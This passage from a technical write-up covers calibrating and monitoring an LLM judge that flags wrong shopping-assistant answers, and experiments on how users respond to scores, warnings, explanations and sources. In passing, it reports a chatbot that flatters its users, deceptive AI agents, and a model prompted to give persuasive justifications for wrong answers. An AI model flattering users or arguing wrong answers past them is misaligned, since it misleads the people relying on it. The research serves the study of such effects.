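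Staff reviewed 116 alerts from the original prompt and judged 98 (84%) worth acting on, but only 65 (56%) met the stricter definition of a bad recommendation. The 84% figure is more relevant to a review queue, where staff may want to see doubtful cases, while the 56% figure matters more if customers are shown a warning such as "this answer may be wrong".

A judge with this many false alarms can still be useful to staff, because a cluster of flags can reveal a fault even if many individual flags are wrong. At Target, low scores drew attention to product bundles that included an adult horror novel alongside a children's board book. In a comparison on 99 products, a new method of choosing the bundles reduced the share of flagged recommendations from 41.6% to 9.8%, and these overall rates were enough to choose between the methods.

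### Keeping a live threshold valid

A fixed threshold can go out of date because the judge changes, as at MagicSchool, or because the questions and answers change.

The simplest protection is to fix the exact version of the judge, the prompt and the settings. LiteLLM turns off automatic fallbacks for judge calls, so if the chosen model fails, a different one can't silently replace it. Settings can still change by accident. If a developer updates a Bedrock guardrail that uses the Standard grounding check and leaves out the line that selects it, AWS resets the guardrail to Classic, and the threshold would then apply to scores from a different check.

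Vendors may replace a model without notice. Target therefore records the average score and the share of responses flagged in every run, and compares them with the previous seven days. It warns staff if the average score falls by 1.5 points or the flagged share rises by 15 percentage points. To catch slower changes, it also compares the last seven days with the last 30, and warns staff if the average falls by one point or the flagged share rises by 10 percentage points.

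Nesen and colleagues chose these limits by judgement and haven't yet tested how quickly the limits detect a problem. They would have caught MagicSchool's incident immediately, but they could miss smaller changes that matter to users. If the share of answers with a warning rose from 3% to 12%, customers would see four times as many warnings, but the nine-percentage-point rise would be too small to trigger either check.

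These comparisons also can't identify the cause of a change. To find it, a developer needs to rescore a fixed set of answers at regular intervals. If their scores move, the judge or its settings have changed. If their scores stay the same while live scores fall, the live questions or answers have changed. If the set has human labels, the developer can also use it to choose a new threshold before switching judges.

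A fixed set of labelled examples gradually stops resembling what users ask, so the developer also needs fresh labels from live traffic. Labelling a random sample of flagged answers gives the flag's current precision.

To estimate recall, people have to check unflagged answers as well as flagged ones. Suppose a shop's assistant gives 10,000 answers a week and flags 1,000. Staff check 200 flagged answers and find 80 wrong, so about 400 of the 1,000 are wrong. They also check 300 of the 9,000 unflagged answers and find 6 wrong, or 2%, which suggests that about 180 wrong answers went unflagged. Recall is then about 400 out of 580, or 69%.

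That estimate is rough because it depends on only six errors. The 95% range for the unflagged error rate is about 0.7% to 4.3%, so recall could be from about 50% to 86%, even if the estimate for flagged answers is exact. Combining several weeks' samples would narrow the range, as long as the judge and the mix of questions stayed the same.

The developer has to sample unflagged answers at random, or know each answer's chance of being selected and weight the results accordingly. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a Foundry feature that selects the live exchanges likely to be most informative, arguing that scoring all of them is wasteful. Such a selection can help staff find faults, but its error rate can't be used to estimate the error rate among all unflagged answers. It could easily miss the 60-day reply, because a short, fluent answer to a routine question doesn't look unusual.

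## Experiments on how users respond to scores and warnings

A warning on the 60-day reply could lead a customer to trust the assistant less, stop agreeing with its answer, check the returns page, or end up with the right answer, which is 30 days. Researchers measure these effects as trust, agreement, checking and the accuracy of the final decision. Accuracy matters most, and a score or warning can change the other three without improving it.

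Trust is a poor measure of accuracy. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, found that users' trust did not always match answer quality. A warning can also lower trust without much changing what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, some participants saw a banner saying that the chatbot tended to flatter its users. They rated the chatbot as less objective, but the banner had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

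The experiments below tested how users respond to aids such as general warnings, the answering model's own confidence, scores that researchers wrote by hand, explanations and links to sources. None clearly tested a real score from a separate judge, so they are only indirect evidence about warnings based on a judge.

### Confidence in an answer, its steps or its words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured all four outcomes in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They asked 192 people in the US, none of them in medical jobs, eight hard yes/no medical questions. Each question came with an answer that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, and half of them were wrong. Participants could follow the answer's links or search Google before deciding.

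The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw only the answers. The second also saw a bar with a single percentage, the model's estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split each answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

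| Uncertainty shown for | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | Agreed with the AI | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.58 | 67% | 34% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 3.50 | 66% | no clear change | 4.09 | 62% |
| Steps | 3.44 | 67% | 25% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Words | 3.62 | 73% | no clear change | 4.16 | 65% |

The whole-answer percentage, the display most similar to a judge's overall score, made people less sure of their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. The step-by-step diagram also made them less sure, and it reduced web searches. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI. No display reliably changed accuracy. Accuracy was lower with the whole-answer percentage, but the difference could be due to chance.

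A good warning would lower agreement with wrong answers without changing agreement with correct ones. Without a display, people accepted 52% of the wrong answers and 83% of the correct ones. With the whole-answer percentage, they accepted 55% and 77%. Both changes were in the wrong direction, though they may again be due to chance. With the shaded words, they accepted 57% and 89%, so the shading seems to have made answers more convincing whether or not they were right.

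Participants who saw the diagram searched the web less, possibly because they treated it as a substitute for checking. Most of the searches they skipped were on correct answers, where searching would have gained them little. They searched on 34% of the questions where the AI was wrong, about the same as the overall rate without a display, and on only 16% of those where it was right. They also followed fewer links, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many.

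Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy didn't improve because the model's confidence was often too high and the questions were so hard that checking didn't always help. One participant who reported checking carefully and felt very confident got half the answers wrong. The researchers also chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small improvement. Scores from a well-calibrated judge might help users more than the percentages in this experiment, which weren't recalibrated.

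### General warnings and colour-coded scores

An earlier experiment found that even a general warning can help people recognise errors. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 answers each from GPT-3.5. Six were genuine, six contained small fabrications and six contained large ones. Half the participants saw a notice on every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The table gives the average accuracy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

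| Type of answer | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Small fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Large fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

When every answer carried a notice, the share that people recognised as inaccurate rose from 25% to 32% for small fabrications and from 48% to 57% for large ones. The notice was the same on every answer, so people couldn't use it to pick out the wrong ones, but it seems to have made them read more carefully. They still missed about two-thirds of the small fabrications, and the notice did not change how often they liked or shared false answers.

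In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) tested displays much closer to a judge's score. They showed 104 employees of a technology company one answer about Beyoncé's films, roughly half of it wrong, next to a Wikipedia passage. The participants then saw six versions of the answer with a score for each word or phrase, shown as a number or as a colour from red to green. The researchers had written the scores by hand to match the errors, so the experiment simulated a judge that was always right.

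All six displays raised trust in the model, from 2.63 out of 7 to between 3.21 and 3.62, even though they exposed errors. The 87 people who had initially rated the answer's accuracy as low or middling trusted the model more after seeing the scores, apparently because the scores confirmed their doubts. Trust fell among the 17 who had initially rated its accuracy as high.

That pattern may not be a sensible correction, because the second group was small and people who start with unusually high ratings tend to give lower ones later anyway. Everyone also saw the plain version first, so some of the rise in trust may have come from the order. Participants did not make a decision with the answer, so the study can't show whether the scores improved accuracy.

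Two other displays showed which parts of the Wikipedia passage the answer came from. Both also raised trust, but participants said the displays made the answer harder to check. A developer who chose a design by its trust ratings would have approved both despite this problem.

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared four ways of handling passages with low factuality scores in a study with 148 people. Removing those passages or making them vague led to higher trust than highlighting them. That trust is deserved only if the scores are right. If a judge wrongly gives "30 days" a low score and the software deletes it, the customer can't notice the mistake.

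### Explanations, passages and sources

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing how users respond to a second model's verdict. Their 162 participants each checked 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, a second saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation.

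The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the explanations came from GPT-OSS-20b, the same model that had produced the answers, and the researchers had prompted it to justify each answer.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
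| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers spotted (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Both of those rows include the correct answers that people accepted. The row for correct judgements adds the wrong answers they rejected, and the row for accepted answers adds the wrong ones they accepted. If $d$ is the share of wrong answers that people spotted and 30% of answers were wrong, then

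$$\text{correct judgements} - \text{accepted} = 0.3d - 0.3(1-d) = 0.3(2d-1).$$

For the group with AI explanations the difference is −5.7 percentage points, so $d$ is about 40%.

The differences in overall accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, because the people who read AI explanations accepted nearly all the correct answers, which offset the errors they missed. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, this group would have missed most of the errors but still been right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the group with the full article. Experiments on warnings therefore need to report accuracy on wrong answers separately.

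The prompt told the model to defend the answer, so this was not a fair test of a judge. Sometimes the model still argued that a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when a judge misses an error and gives a persuasive reason for passing the answer. A customer who reads "This answer is consistent with the shop's policy" under the 60-day reply may be worse off than one who sees no verdict.

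In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with links to sources. They gave 308 people eight yes/no questions, with answers from an imaginary AI that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answers correct |
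|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised users' agreement with both correct and wrong answers, while sources raised it only for correct answers and lowered it for wrong ones. Overall accuracy was close to guessing because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a trial, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the accuracy levels.

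Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, although the links led to real and mostly accurate pages. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked still got most questions wrong, but they answered 37% correctly, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click. Part of that gap may be because careful people click more.

### Reading a missing warning as approval

A system that warns about some answers also affects how people read the others. Researchers who study false news call this the implied truth effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, reports that Pennycook and colleagues found that misinformation labels led people to trust unlabelled content more, because they assumed it had passed a fact check.

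Some extra trust in unflagged answers is reasonable if the judge is good. In the earlier example of a judge that caught 60% of wrong answers, an unflagged answer had a 5% chance of being wrong. With a judge that caught only 20%, the chance would be 9%, barely below the base rate of 10%. A user can't tell these two judges apart from the screen and might trust their unflagged answers equally.

None of the experiments described here tested the implied truth effect on AI answers. Nahar and colleagues couldn't observe it because their warning appeared on every answer. The nearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues. One of their participants called an answer without links "a red flag", and 29 said they had gone against the AI's answer when it gave no sources. These participants took the absence of sources as a warning, but their responses still show that users of AI systems draw conclusions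 from what a screen leaves out.

A direct test would randomly assign people to see either no warnings or warnings on some answers, then compare how often each group accepts the same wrong answers that have no warning in either version. If the group that sees warnings accepts more of them, the developer has to subtract that harm from the benefit of the warnings catching other errors.

Labeling the answers that pass, the obvious remedy, could make the problem worse, because a pass can be weak evidence that an answer is correct. *HoT* (2025) describes a method for highlighting the facts an answer relies on. Because highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers, the study used a separate judge, Gemini-3-Flash, to rate its confidence in each highlight. The judge gave a high rating to 79.2% of the highlights in correct answers and 73.0% of those in wrong ones. If half of the answers are wrong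 and all have the same number of highlights, a highly rated highlight has only a 52% chance of belonging to a correct answer.

Low ratings were more informative, since they were over twice as common among wrong answers (13.8%) as among correct ones (6.0%). The researchers suggest that showing the ratings might reduce misplaced trust, but these figures measure how the ratings relate to correctness, not how users respond to them. The figures are a reason to show users low ratings but not reassuring ones. Developers should still distinguish answers that the judge passed from those it never scored, perhaps by labelling the latter "not checked".

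### When most warnings are false alarms

Users may stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. MagicSchool's analysts had to work through their false alarms, but a customer can ignore a warning. If warnings are independent and have a precision of 40%, there is a 22% chance that the first three a customer sees are all on correct answers. With a precision of 7%, the chance is 80%.

*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people respond to deceptive AI agents, cites computer security research in which users often disregarded fixed notices because of "warning fatigue". This is good reason to expect the same with warnings on AI answers, but the security research didn't measure that. None of the experiments here both varied the share of false alarms on AI answers and followed the same users for weeks.

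In Nahar and colleagues' study, by contrast, a constant notice made people more vigilant and did not lower their ratings of genuine answers. But the task took participants only about 13 minutes, too short for much fatigue to develop. In addition, two-thirds of the answers were wrong, so the notice was usually justified. In a product where 5% of answers are wrong, the same notice would appear on a correct answer 95% of the time.

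People who believe a false alarm may reject a correct answer. The study of image labels cites work by Hoes and colleagues in which measures against misinformation also made people more suspicious of authentic information. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), an experiment on false news, warnings attributed to AI were slightly more effective overall than those attributed to other sources. If AI warnings are persuasive, they help when the judge is right, but false alarms can do real damage before users learn to ignore them.

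### Numbers that look like probabilities

Suppose the judge gives the 60-day reply 82 out of 100 because it is clear and polite. A customer who sees "82%" will probably take it as the chance that the reply is true. The number would be misleading even if the judge had applied its rubric perfectly.

In their comments, Villavicencio and colleagues' participants described reading such numbers in different ways. One started checking seriously when the figure was around 50%. Others complained that they did not know where the figure came from, or noticed that it did not match the quality of the answers. The researchers concluded that people often used it as a general cue to be careful, not as an exact measure of reliability. They did not ask participants what a given percentage meant to them, so the experiment can't show how many took it literally.

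If a developer does show customers a number, it should be an error rate measured on labelled answers, such as "About 1 in 4 answers with a score like this were wrong." The developer can check that claim, whereas customers have to guess what "quality score: 82" means. Estimating the error rate still requires enough recent labels on similar questions, and none of the experiments here tested whether people make better decisions when they see it.

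Verbal warnings avoid the false precision of numerical scores, but their wording matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied how people respond when a model expresses uncertainty. According to Villavicencio and colleagues' summary, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, and an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. In both cases the model was expressing doubt about its own answer. People might respond differently to a judge's doubt about another model's answer.

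### What to put on the screen

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so they can't rank the designs precisely. They do suggest what each is likely to do:

| Design | Best evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number | lowered people's confidence in their own answers, with no gain in accuracy | users may read it as the chance that the answer is true |
| Label or general warning | people recognised 6 to 9 percentage points more of the fabricated answers | users may learn to ignore it |
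| Stated reason | sped up checking, but people missed more errors | a persuasive reason can support a wrong verdict |
| Marked claim | three of four colour-coded designs made checking feel easier | shading words by probability raised agreement with the AI |
| Link to a source | cut agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% | most people never open it |

The colours marking claims matched the real errors in Do and colleagues' study, but in Villavicencio and colleagues' study they showed the probability the model had assigned to each word, which is different from whether a claim is true. Marking a claim may therefore help users if the judge can locate the error, and mislead them if it can't. Do and colleagues' participants also preferred marks on whole phrases to marks on single words, by 53% to 27%. Neither design with numbers made the answer clearly easier to check.

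Warnings are more useful if they tell people what to do. In *MUSE* (2026), a study of a tool for supervising AI agents that analyse data, participants were more likely to act on a warning that came with a clear fix than on one that required expert judgement. They succeeded at 90% of tasks with the two versions of the tool that warned about possible mistakes and 50% with the version that did not. The versions may have differed in other ways, so the warnings may not explain the whole difference.

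Contradictions in an explanation can also help users notice wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but 70% when it contradicted itself. In one contradictory explanation, the AI said that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. A judge that finds such a contradiction can show the user both statements, which is better than asking the user to trust a score.

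For the 60-day reply, the most promising warning would probably mark "60 days", say that it conflicts with the returns policy, and show the sentence that gives the limit as 30 days. Showing the sentence matters because few people follow links. Also, in Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw short passages spotted twice as many errors as those who saw an AI's explanation. If the judge has no policy to quote, the warning can only say that nobody has confirmed the return period and tell the customer where to check it.

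A developer can measure whether such a warning works by giving two groups of test users the same flagged, wrong answers and showing the warning to only one group. If 20% of people catch the error without the warning and 44% catch it with the warning, then of the 80 people in every 100 who would have been misled, 24 no longer are. That is 30%, the value of $e$ used in the earlier cost examples. The developer should run the same test on correct answers with false alarms, to find out how many people reject a right answer because of the warning.
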